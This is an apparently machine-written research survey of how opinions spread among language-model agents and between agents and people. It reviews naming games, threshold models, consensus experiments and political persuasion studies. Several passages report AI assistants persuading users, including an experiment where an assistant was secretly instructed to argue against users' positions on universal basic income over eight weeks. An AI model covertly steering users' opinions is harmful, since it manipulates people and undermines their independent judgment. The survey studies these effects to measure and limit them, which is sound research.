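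In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran 448 trials with seven open models on a simulated platform where they controlled agents' exposure to posts. Agents' wording converged when they saw a feed of one another's posts. They also varied how many accounts wrote adversarial posts while keeping the number of views constant. Posts from four accounts did not reliably change other agents' positions more than posts from one account did. Under Centola and Macy's theory of complex contagion, several sources should be more effective than one source repeated, so this result does not support applying the theory to such agents.

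*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared agents that debated with agents that worked alone using the same amount of computation. After debating, three agents provided little more independent judgment than one, while the isolated agents stayed considerably more independent. Debating groups were also unanimously wrong more often in all three models tested.

Agents in these experiments clearly responded to one another, although Li, Li and Zhou found almost no response on Moltbook. The results may differ because researchers looked for responses at different times. In a debate, the other agents' arguments are in the prompt when an agent answers. On Moltbook, researchers looked for an effect in later posts, which may have been on other subjects and written when the arguments were no longer in the prompt.

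## Networks that mix people and agents

People cannot post on Moltbook, so any opinion shift there involves only agents. On X and many other platforms, people and agents share one network. When an agent adopts a product or repeats a claim, its human contacts see more support for it and may then pass it on themselves.

### Adoption thresholds of people and agents

Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025; final version in *npj Complexity*, November 2026) compared how much support from others people and agents need before they adopt something. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, they repeated an experiment in which two samples of people (277 and 284) had made choices about an energy policy and a messaging app, this time with agents running five language models. They used the choices to estimate adoption thresholds, which were generally lower for agents than for people,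 although GPT-5 was an exception.

The researchers then used these thresholds to simulate how far adoption would spread through 18 networks of real school friendships. They treated some members as people and the others as agents, and gave each a threshold from the matching measurements. Members adopted once enough of their friends had. Across 155,520 simulations, adoption spread faster and further with more agents. When 20 percent of members were agents, the spread was 1.14 times as large as with no agents in the weaker case and 2.22 times as large in the stronger one.

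Nobody observed this spread. The study used real human choices, but none of its participants saw an agent adopt anything, and the friendship networks included no agents.

Granovetter's threshold model shows how a few agents could change what people do. Let a be the share of agents, and let F_P(x) and F_A(x) be the proportions of people and agents with thresholds at or below x. For the whole group,

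F(x) = (1 − a)F_P(x) + aF_A(x)

Suppose 100 people can all see one another. Ten have adopted an app, and the other 90 will join once 20 percent have, so adoption stays at 10 percent. Now replace ten of the 90 with agents that need only 10 percent. The agents join, adoption reaches 20 percent, and the remaining 80 people follow, although their thresholds have not changed. With nine agents, adoption would stop at 19 percent. If people needed 40 percent, ten agents would raise adoption to 20 percent, and no one else would join. The effect of a given number of agents therefore depends heavily on the thresholds of the people around them.

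Total adoption can also rise without any change among people. If 10 percent of an all-human network adopts, and agents that all adopt then replace a fifth of its members, total adoption rises to 28 percent even if the share of people who adopt stays at 10 percent. Researchers therefore have to count people separately to learn whether agents shift human behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that people treat an agent's choice like a friend's. They may discount it if they recognise that it comes from an agent, which would weaken the effect. Thresholds may depend on how many friends a member has, as they did for Baumann and Starnini's agents. Any extra adoption could be hard to undo, however. In their agent-only simulations, Banerjee and Moghaddas found that consensus was far harder to remove than to establish.

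### A debate about red meat on a small grid

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, had people and agents read one another's statements on whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The researchers filled a grid of 25 positions with prepared statements, in their example 14 answering yes in one half and 11 answering no in the other. A participant assigned to a position saw its previous statement and those of its neighbours, three to five statements in all. The participant chose one and rewrote it, and the new text replaced the position's previous statement. This continued until every position had changed eight times.

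They filled the grid with people, with agents running Grok-4-Fast, or with equal numbers of both. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored each statement as 1 (yes), −1 (no) or 0 (neutral or presenting both sides). Polarization is the variance of these scores,

P = [(z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²]/N

where zᵢ is the score at position i and z̄ is the average over all N positions. A 14–11 split gives 0.99, and full agreement gives 0. The second measure is the correlation between the score at each position and the average score of its neighbours.

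| Participants | Runs | Final polarization | Final neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Agents | 21 | 0.36 on average | 0.33 on average |
| Half people, half agents | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Neighbour correlation measures clustering, although Gaubert and colleagues read a high value as agreement. If the top half of the grid said yes and the bottom half said no, the correlation would be high even though polarization was near its maximum. If everyone agreed, there would be no variation to correlate. The mixed grid's correlation of 0.61 therefore means that its remaining differences lay in patches of similar statements.

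The mixed grid ended with the least polarization, but the human and mixed conditions ran only once each. The confidence interval reported for the agent-only runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, so a single agent-only run could easily have ended at 0.20 or 0.45. If grids with people vary as much, the difference between the human and mixed results could be due to chance.

The instructions also encouraged agreement. Participants had to choose the answer "this group would most likely agree with" and then revise it to reflect the group's views. Someone who has just read statements from both sides might write a balanced summary, which scores 0 whatever the writer's own opinion is. When the researchers asked agents for their own opinions in another 21 runs, final polarization averaged 0.57 instead of 0.36.

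Each person in the human grid filled one position once and then left, and someone new continued from the rewritten statement. The grid therefore used 200 people, and no participant's opinion had a chance to develop over the eight rounds. The experiment shows how statements changed as they passed from one participant to the next, which is relevant to social media, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

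### Agreement with different shares of agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the same participants throughout and varied the share of agents. In each session, 24 participants played 40 rounds of a game much like the naming game. The software paired them at random, and both partners wrote one sentence describing the same abstract figure, which was made of simple geometric shapes. They then saw each other's sentence and earned more if the two were similar. The human participants were recruited from universities in China, wrote in English, and knew that some partners might be AI. The agents ran Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that accepts images.

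Consensus strength is the average similarity between all pairs of sentences in the last round, measured with embeddings:

| Agents | People | Consensus strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

With three agents, the group agreed slightly more than groups of people alone did. The agents also tended to move toward the people's way of describing the figure, though three agents are too few to establish this statistically. With eight or more, people moved toward the agents' wording significantly more than the agents moved toward the people's. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number disrupts agreement, and a large number restores it around the agents' wording.

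The score dips in the middle partly because it averages over all pairs, including those of one person and one agent. These mixed pairs make up 23 percent of all pairs in the group with three agents and 52 percent in the group with twelve. If people and agents each settled on their own style, the score would fall most in evenly divided groups, even if people agreed with one another as much as before. Mixed pairs cannot fully explain the dip, because the group with eight agents scored lower than the one with twelve.

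The group with three agents and the one with 18 scored about the same, but agreed on very different descriptions. The first used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the second listed triangles and squares, though nobody had asked for geometric descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much they drew comparisons with real things, the descriptions averaged 0.80 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. The agents already resembled one another before the first round and changed their wording less than people did, so the shared wording moved toward theirs. People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with its final description.

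A shared built-in leaning can therefore act somewhat like a block of committed agents, even though no agent has been told to hold its position. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly in groups with eight agents. When they told the agents to keep their own wording, consensus strength fell by a further 9.6 percent. Telling them to imitate their partners did not significantly change it. When they replaced the model with a smaller one that described the figure less consistently, consensus rose to 0.725. So the share of agents at which they disrupt agreement depends on the model.

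A questionnaire after the game also tested whether people discount agents' descriptions. Participants looked at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. With other influences held constant, they rated descriptions 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale if they thought an AI had written them. They were more willing to adopt descriptions close to the group's average. The reluctance toward AI disappeared in the group with 18 agents, where agents had largely set that average, but that group had only six people.

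All these comparisons use one session per condition. Chen and colleagues got their small p-values largely by comparing members of different groups, but the 24 people and agents in a group influenced one another for 40 rounds, so their results are not independent. Another group with eight agents might have agreed easily.

### Why mixed pairs may fail to agree

An experiment with pairs suggests that the trouble in mixed groups involves meaning as well as style. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), two partners took turns describing figures so that the other could pick the right one from a grid of ten. Each pair played 50 turns, covering all ten figures in each of five blocks. The AI partner was GPT-5, and people were not told what kind of partner they had.

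| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct in last block | Words per message in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | about 99% | 56 |
| One of each | 54% | about 70% | 30 |

Pairs of people quickly settled on short comparisons, such as "the ice skater". Pairs of GPT-5 agents kept using long, mostly geometric descriptions and almost never made a mistake by the end. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the agent did not adopt. In human pairs and GPT-5 pairs, speakers were more likely to reuse descriptions that had worked than those that had failed. GPT-5 did not show this difference when describing figures to a person.

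Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. The messages became as short as those between people, and 59 percent of its partners took it for a human. But mixed pairs still chose the right figure less often than human pairs and shared less vocabulary. Experiments with agents alone could therefore overestimate how quickly a mixed population will agree.

These pairs had no larger group to follow, which may explain why they did worse than Chen and colleagues' group with three agents. In that group, each person met another person in most rounds, so people could develop a common description and agents could adopt it.

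### People who face a united group of agents

In both games, the participants had a reason to coordinate and little reason to defend a position. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, studied opinions instead. They put each of 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Each person discussed one factual claim and one question of values and reported an opinion from −50 to 50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds. The researchers set up three conditions:

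- All three agents opposed the person throughout.
- One agent opposed the person and two agreed.
- One agent opposed the person at first, then the other two switched sides in the third and fourth rounds.

On factual claims, people's opinions changed fastest and most when all the agents disagreed with them, and least when only one did. These differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values. The results count movement in either direction, and some people became more convinced of their original view, especially if the agents seemed repetitive or coordinated. When the analysis took direction into account, the difference between unanimous opposition and gradual switching was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

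The third condition resembles what a person might see when watching a cascade among agents. By the end, its participants had gained more confidence on factual claims than those who faced a single opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even if the information stays the same. Some participants became suspicious when agents switched sides without explanation.

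People may also respond differently to agents than to other people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites earlier work which found that people conform less to robots and virtual characters than to humans on simple perceptual tasks, but conform to robots more when the answer is uncertain, such as when judging emotions. This would make agents most influential on questions where people are unsure of the answer.

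An experiment in a more realistic setting found no clear change of opinion. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025), 122 people, one at a time, used a simulated platform with 30 agents. Polarized agents changed how people perceived the debate but did not significantly change their opinions. The agents posted nothing new while a person was using the platform, and the agents in Lee and Lee's experiment followed assigned positions. Neither experiment could therefore show people and agents shifting one another's opinions, the feedback that would distinguish a mixed network from an audience reading agents' posts.

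### When less disagreement is a shift

Faster agreement, wider adoption and less conflict are separate effects, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Lower thresholds would help an app spread faster, but would also help a minority opinion grow, which could increase conflict. In Chen and colleagues' groups, a moderate number of agents reduced agreement. Gaubert and colleagues suggest that agents may have reduced polarization by writing statements that bridged the two sides, or just by adding noise.

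Polarization scores also don't show whether the two sides compromised or one side won. If 14 statements are in favor and 11 are against, polarization is 0.99 and the average opinion is 0.12. Polarization falls to 0 whether all 25 statements become neutral or the 11 against switch to in favor, but the average moves only slightly in the first case, to 0, and rises to 1 in the second.

In Gaubert and colleagues' mixed grid, the yes side won at least a partial victory, because the statements answering no disappeared after starting with 11 of the 25 positions. Only yes and neutral statements remained, and a final polarization of 0.20 means there were about 18 of one and seven of the other. The average therefore rose from 0.12 to 0.72 if 18 were yes, or to 0.28 if seven were.

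It is less clear whether this was an emergent shift. The researchers built in some convergence by asking for the group's view, but they did not ask participants to drop one side. The human grid also fell from about 0.99 to 0.45 without any agents, so roughly two thirds of the reduction in the mixed grid might have happened anyway. The loss of one side could even be an improvement if participants were responding to good evidence, and the agents' statements often cited bodies such as the World Health Organization. That defence would not apply to a question of values, and a site's operators could easily mistake the silencing of a minority for successful mediation.

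To test this, researchers would need to run many separate networks, keep the same people throughout, and ask them privately about their own opinions before and after. If networks vary as much as the agent-only grids did, detecting a difference of 0.25 in polarization with 80 percent probability would take about 23 networks per condition. With Gaubert and colleagues' design, the human and mixed conditions together would require about 6,900 people.

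Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, studied 1,875 people in 125 networks of 15, adding two simple bots to some of them. The bots followed fixed rules and did not use language models. Bots that passed on the most similar word their neighbours had found improved a group's performance when the search was relatively easy. Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues (2025), in *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots*, describe experiments on Reddit, Wikipedia and the charity site DonorsChoose that test whether AI agents influence people less than humans do without a convincing rationale.

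## One model with many users: opinion shifts without contact between agents

Most people who use AI use it as an assistant that answers one person at a time, rather than as an account in a network. More than a billion people use such assistants. The copies of a model that answer them don't read one another's conversations, so opinions can't pass directly between copies. But the copies share their training, and if it has left them with a leaning, they may push a great many people in the same direction.

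Suppose ten million people ask the same AI assistant whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and the assistant tends to describe the benefits first and at greater length. Some of these people become slightly more favourable to the charge, so support rises although nobody planned it. A pollster might mistake the rise for a cascade, but it is not emergent, because no agent influenced another.

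A large number of users doesn't produce such a shift by itself. Suppose each answer moves its reader by a random amount, up or down, with a standard deviation of one point. If any two answers have a correlation of ρ, the average movement of N readers has a standard deviation of

√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

For a million readers and uncorrelated answers (ρ = 0), this is 0.001 points. With a correlation of 0.01, it is 0.1 points, a hundred times as much, because adding readers averages out only the variation that the answers don't share.

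The population average also depends on how many people's opinions an assistant shifts. For example, if 5 percent of people shift by 10 points, the average moves by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, before any of them has talked to anyone else. Researchers know much more about the size of these shifts than about the share of people who shift.

### The effect of one persuasive conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, agreement rose by 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6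 points when it was told to supply facts and evidence.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be equal in size. This gain is slightly larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. An ordinary update could therefore change how strongly an assistant sways its users, perhaps without the developer noticing.

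In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the same thing during election campaigns. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that in the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Much of the effect seemed to come from the use of facts. Conversations with a model arguing for the Canadian candidate Pierre Poilievre raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told the model to avoid facts and evidence.

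The researchers assigned the two sides at random so that the experiments would not shift opinion overall. If every copy of an assistant leaned the same way, there would be no opposing half to offset the effect.

These effects fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American election experiment, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. After five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

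How quickly people drift back matters a great deal for a weak leaning that acts on them for years. Suppose that every week a person's opinion x moves a fraction w of the way toward the assistant's position b and, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, a fraction g of the way back to where it started:

x(t+1) = x(t) + w[b − x(t)] + g[x(0) − x(t)]

If a person starts at 50, the assistant is at 80 and w = 0.001, then without any drift back (g = 0) the person reaches 51.5 after a year and eventually approaches 80. With g = 0.2, which leaves about 38 percent of a single shift after a month, the person never gets beyond 50.15. At that constant rate, almost nothing of a shift would remain after seven months, but the latest follow-up found about 14 percent. Part of the change may therefore last, and small shifts could then add up over years.

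### How rarely the subject comes up

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

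| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the open conversation would shift opinions by about 12 points, close to the laboratory results, and the covert campaign would shift them by a little over one. The covert estimate is uncertain because its confidence interval extends down to zero.

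Much of the difference arose because the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive version had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the figure to 60 percent by the end. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, usually in a few sentences. It would have had fewer chances to discuss other subjects, since abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026 were about elections or voting.

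Rarity is not the whole explanation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no further. Brief asides may be weak arguments. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, the models made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

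Users given the persuasive version were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) suggests that such suspicion weakens the persuasion. Outside a study, people also hear the other side from friends, news and advertisements, and Vargiu and Nai point out that people can ignore an assistant altogether.

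The field experiment is good evidence against a large effect from a hidden campaign on a single issue, but weaker evidence about an unplanned leaning. The comparison group used the same underlying models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, so any leaning those models already had acted on both groups and the comparison could not detect it. A leaning that comes from training could also affect answers on hundreds of subjects, whereas the covert instruction dealt with one. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare users of an assistant with similar people who use none, or give people assistants with different leanings.

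### Suggestions inside a user's own sentences

A writing assistant can shift a user's opinion on a subject without raising it, because the user has already chosen to write about it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that completed their sentences with a bias for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

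Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) continued this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments and 2,582 participants. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' reported attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

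The researchers deliberately built the bias into these assistants, so the experiments show what effects a bias can have but don't measure how biased ordinary products are. People also rarely write essays on the death penalty. But when they use an assistant to write about politics, others may read the result, and the assistant's bias can then reach people who never used it, under the name of someone they know.

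### How alike the answers are

If different assistants leaned in different directions, their effects on the population would partly cancel out. How much they cancel out depends on how similar the assistants' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen series produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

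Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a proper comparison. The original article compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same request will score higher than that even if their ideas differ. In the critics' tests, 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

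The critics also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. With 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of answers compared time to a river and 13.6 percent to a weaver, fewer than chose a sculptor or a pickpocket. Some answers offered several comparisons, so these groups overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that "time" was one of the least varied of 12 topics, and that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

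Both studies give only indirect evidence about opinions. Models that all compare time to a river may still disagree about taxes. Embeddings are also a poor measure of which side an answer takes, which was a problem in the Moltbook studies too. A better test is to give every model the same political choice. De Marzo and colleagues did this with nine models, and most leaned the same way on most pairs of opinions. Competition between assistants may therefore offset opinion shifts less than one would hope, although groups that argued drifted politically in different ways depending on the model.

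### The loop through published text

Copies of an assistant can still influence one another indirectly. One copy helps a user write an article, which the user publishes. Another copy finds the article in a web search, perhaps the same day, and the text enters its prompt. Months later, a developer may include the article in the training data for the next model. The agents are then interacting, and a leaning they already shared can reinforce itself.

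Experiments support several links of this chain. The writing experiments show that an assistant's leaning can enter text that people write. Such text can influence readers even without a conversation. In three experiments with 4,829 people, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), messages written by language models changed attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Brockers and colleagues demonstrated the last link, from text back to model, by training a model on posts with a chosen opinion, which changed where discussions on climate change ended up.

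*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closest to testing how people absorb a bias through repeated contact, but it used faces instead of opinions. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33 percent of cases when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their own judgements became more biased as a result. None of these experiments tracks a political opinion from one model through people's writing to the next model.

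A simple calculation shows when the loop would matter. Suppose assistants write a share s of the text on some subject. Each new generation takes on the average position of all that text and adds a leaning of b points from its own training, while the position of what people write stays fixed. The average position p of the text, measured from the human position, then settles where

p = s(p + b), so p = sb/(1 − s)

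With s = 0.3 and b = 10, the text ends up 4.3 points from the human position, compared with 3 points if assistants learned only from people. With s = 0.8, it ends up 40 points away instead of 8. The loop adds little while people write most of the text and keep their own views. If their writing starts to follow the assistants, it limits the shift less. Developers can weaken the loop by filtering training data or correcting the leaning, and they would need to do the same for retrieved pages.

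People can also use the same route to cause a planned shift in opinion. Velez and colleagues mention the worry that campaigns will publish biased material for assistants to find.

### Telling a shared leaning from interaction

The two explanations make different predictions, which researchers can test by changing one condition at a time:

| Change | If agents only share a leaning | If interaction causes the shift |
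|---|---|---|
| Cut off contact between agents | Same result | Smaller shift, or none |
| Start with the opposite majority | Same result | Possibly a different result |
| Enlarge the group | Same average share for each option | Possibly a different average share |

Comparison with isolated agents is the most direct test, because it separates the size of the leaning from the effect of contact. Dependence on history is strong evidence of interaction, because agents that never learn what others chose can't respond to an earlier majority. But agents can interact without showing this dependence. De Marzo and colleagues' groups always returned to renewable energy even though their agents responded to one another.

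The majority choice can become more predictable in larger groups even when agents don't influence each other, because chance differences average out. If isolated agents each choose option A with probability 0.55, A will have the majority in 57 percent of groups of three, 84 percent of groups of 101 and 99.9 percent of groups of 1,001. The share of agents that choose A still averages 55 percent at every size, so researchers should compare that share. A shared leaning can't explain why naming-game agents that were neutral on their own favoured one word more strongly in larger groups.

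To cut off contact between assistants, a developer would have to keep them from reading text that other assistants wrote. The developer could let one set of copies search the live web, restrict another set to an archive from before assistants were common, and ask both the same questions every month. Only the first set would see recent news, so the questions would have to concern matters that recent events hardly affect, or the archive would need recent articles known to be written by people. To test whether past exposure has a lasting effect, the developer could add articles that lean against the copies' current answers to a third set's sources for a few weeks, remove them, and see whether the answers return to where they were. The developer would also have to let the copies' own answers back into those sources, since otherwise nothing could preserve the change.

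Opinion shifts among users need a separate test. Researchers could offer everyone in some randomly chosen towns an assistant with a known leaning, offer everyone in other towns a neutral one, and then survey both users and non-users. If opinions differ between the two groups of towns only among users, the assistant has influenced each user separately. If they also differ among non-users, the shift has spread from person to person as well.

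## What the cases share and which assumptions of the classical models fail

The eight cases differ in how much of the group each agent could see and in whether agreement earned it anything:

| Case | Agents | What each agent sees | Reward for agreement | Outcome | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | Up to 200 live copies of one model; up to 100,000 using stored answers | Its own last five games | Yes | A shared word, sometimes not the one single agents preferred | Words carry no arguments |
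| Following the majority | Usually 50 copies of one model, at most 1,000 | Every other agent's current choice | No | Near-unanimity with many models, sometimes against their leaning | Researchers created the majorities that opposed the leaning |
| Exchanging arguments | 32 copies of a small model with different personas | Short messages from a few neighbours | No | Firmer opinions, and political drift that varied by model | No memory of earlier rounds |
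| Choosing partners | 1,000 copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Messages from contacts it can replace | No | Two opposed camps | Old model, with prompts to persuade others |
| Sharing posts | 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B | A post and how many contacts shared it | Only an instruction to maximize engagement | Large cascades, one from a seed of 1.6% | One small model |
| Chirper.ai and Moltbook | About 32,000 and 185,000 active agents | Posts, replies and feeds | Likes or votes at most | Growing similarity on Chirper.ai, little sign of influence on Moltbook | Nobody controlled what agents read |
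| People and agents together | 1 to 30 agents with one or more people | Text from partners or neighbours | In some experiments | People sometimes moved toward the agents' wording or opinions | Few separate groups |
| One assistant, many users | Separate copies that serve very many people | One user's conversation and any retrieved text | No | Small shifts in ordinary use, larger ones after a persuasive conversation | Researchers chose the direction |

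Evidence of influence is clearest in small groups where researchers controlled everything an agent read, and weakest in the largest populations. When researchers compared several language models, the direction or strength of the result usually differed between them. Classical models do not account for this because they describe separate individuals rather than copies of a few products.

### A stable response rule

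Classical models usually give each member a fixed rule for revising its opinion. Language models nearly follow such a rule as long as the setting stays the same. A single S-shaped curve fitted almost all of the models and opinion pairs that De Marzo and colleagues tested, and the tipping points they calculated from it closely tracked the ones they observed.

The rule changes with the setting, however. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, showed agents one neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far their own answers moved with it. A response of 0.15 means that an agent moves 3 points when the neighbour's opinion moves 20. Yang also measured the response to a group's written arguments, then had six agents debate in ordinary language:

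| Model | Response to one number | Response to a group's arguments | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |

The DeepSeek agents that followed a single number most closely hardly moved when a group argued with them, so a forecast based on pairs would have been backwards. This cannot happen in averaging models, where an agent that responds to one neighbour must respond at least as much to several who agree. Across 15 AI models, the evidence for this reversal is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The response to a group's arguments was a better guide to whether groups converged.

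Classical models also assume that an opinion persists between rounds. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) reports that influence between agents seemed to depend only on the current prompt. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that interaction leaves a model's weights unchanged, so new behaviour may disappear unless the software carries the relevant text into the next prompt.

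Even a good rule for single agents may forecast the group badly. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 of the runs by El and colleagues. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved predictions of single answers in all 16 settings, but how much it helped to forecast the group varied. A standard inequality shows why the two can come apart. Let D be the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, added up over all agents and rounds. The error in a group average that can range over R is then at most

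R√(D/2)

Suppose a rule predicts a probability of 52 percent when the true probability is 50 percent. Each choice adds only 0.0008 to D, but 32 agents make 256 choices in eight rounds, which brings D to about 0.2. On a scale from −1 to 1, where R is 2, the forecast of the group's average opinion could be off by as much as 0.64. The actual error may be far smaller, but testers have to run whole groups to measure it.

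### Opinions as numbers

Starnini and colleagues note that traditional models have largely left out opinions expressed as text. Representing an opinion as a number loses little when the opinion is a choice between two options, but for longer texts the loss depends on what the researcher wants to know. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, a study from November 2026, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues had a language model place short political texts on a seven-point scale. The model's label matched a human annotator's for 62 percent of 1,473 texts and was within one step for 92.5 percent.

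A number therefore describes an agent's opinion fairly well, but it leaves out the reasons that may change the next agent's opinion. When Yang replaced a neighbour's number with a written argument, GPT-5.5's response rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Numbers are adequate for measuring a group's opinions, but a simulation that passes only numbers between agents may misrepresent how those opinions change.

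### Agreement within the range of starting views

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it, so under the averaging and bounded confidence rules, a group can never agree on a position outside its starting range. Groups of language-model agents can move outside that range. When Yang asked groups what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, Qwen groups ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, because the model already had an answer.

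On debatable subjects, such as remote work and nuclear power, groups of the four models in Yang's main comparison stayed within about 1.5 points of their starting average. The assumption that groups average their starting opinions fails on subjects where the model has a firm view, and those subjects differ between models. Claude groups moved 46 points toward rejecting the claim that the Earth is flat, while Gemini groups averaged their starting opinions.

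Yang's test for telling these cases apart is to start groups from different averages. If m₀ is the starting average, p the model's own position and κ the weight of that position, the group should end at

m = (1 − κ)m₀ + κp

Suppose groups that start at 20 and 80 end at 45 and 75. The difference between them has shrunk from 60 points to 30, so κ is 0.5 and p is 70. When κ is near 1, the group is averaging, and when κ is near 0, the starting opinions hardly matter.

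In Dhayalkar's simulations, committed agents had a different effect from the one averaging models predict. When 10 percent of agents never changed their position, the final average moved by at most 0.15, but far fewer runs reached consensus. With one small model, the share fell from 91 to 17 percent. But in the naming game, committed agents could win over the whole group. Whether they win over a population or only divide it seems to depend on the task and the model.

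### Independent errors

Adding members to a group averages out only the errors that they don't share. If the errors of any two of 25 agents have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

25/(1 + 24ρ)

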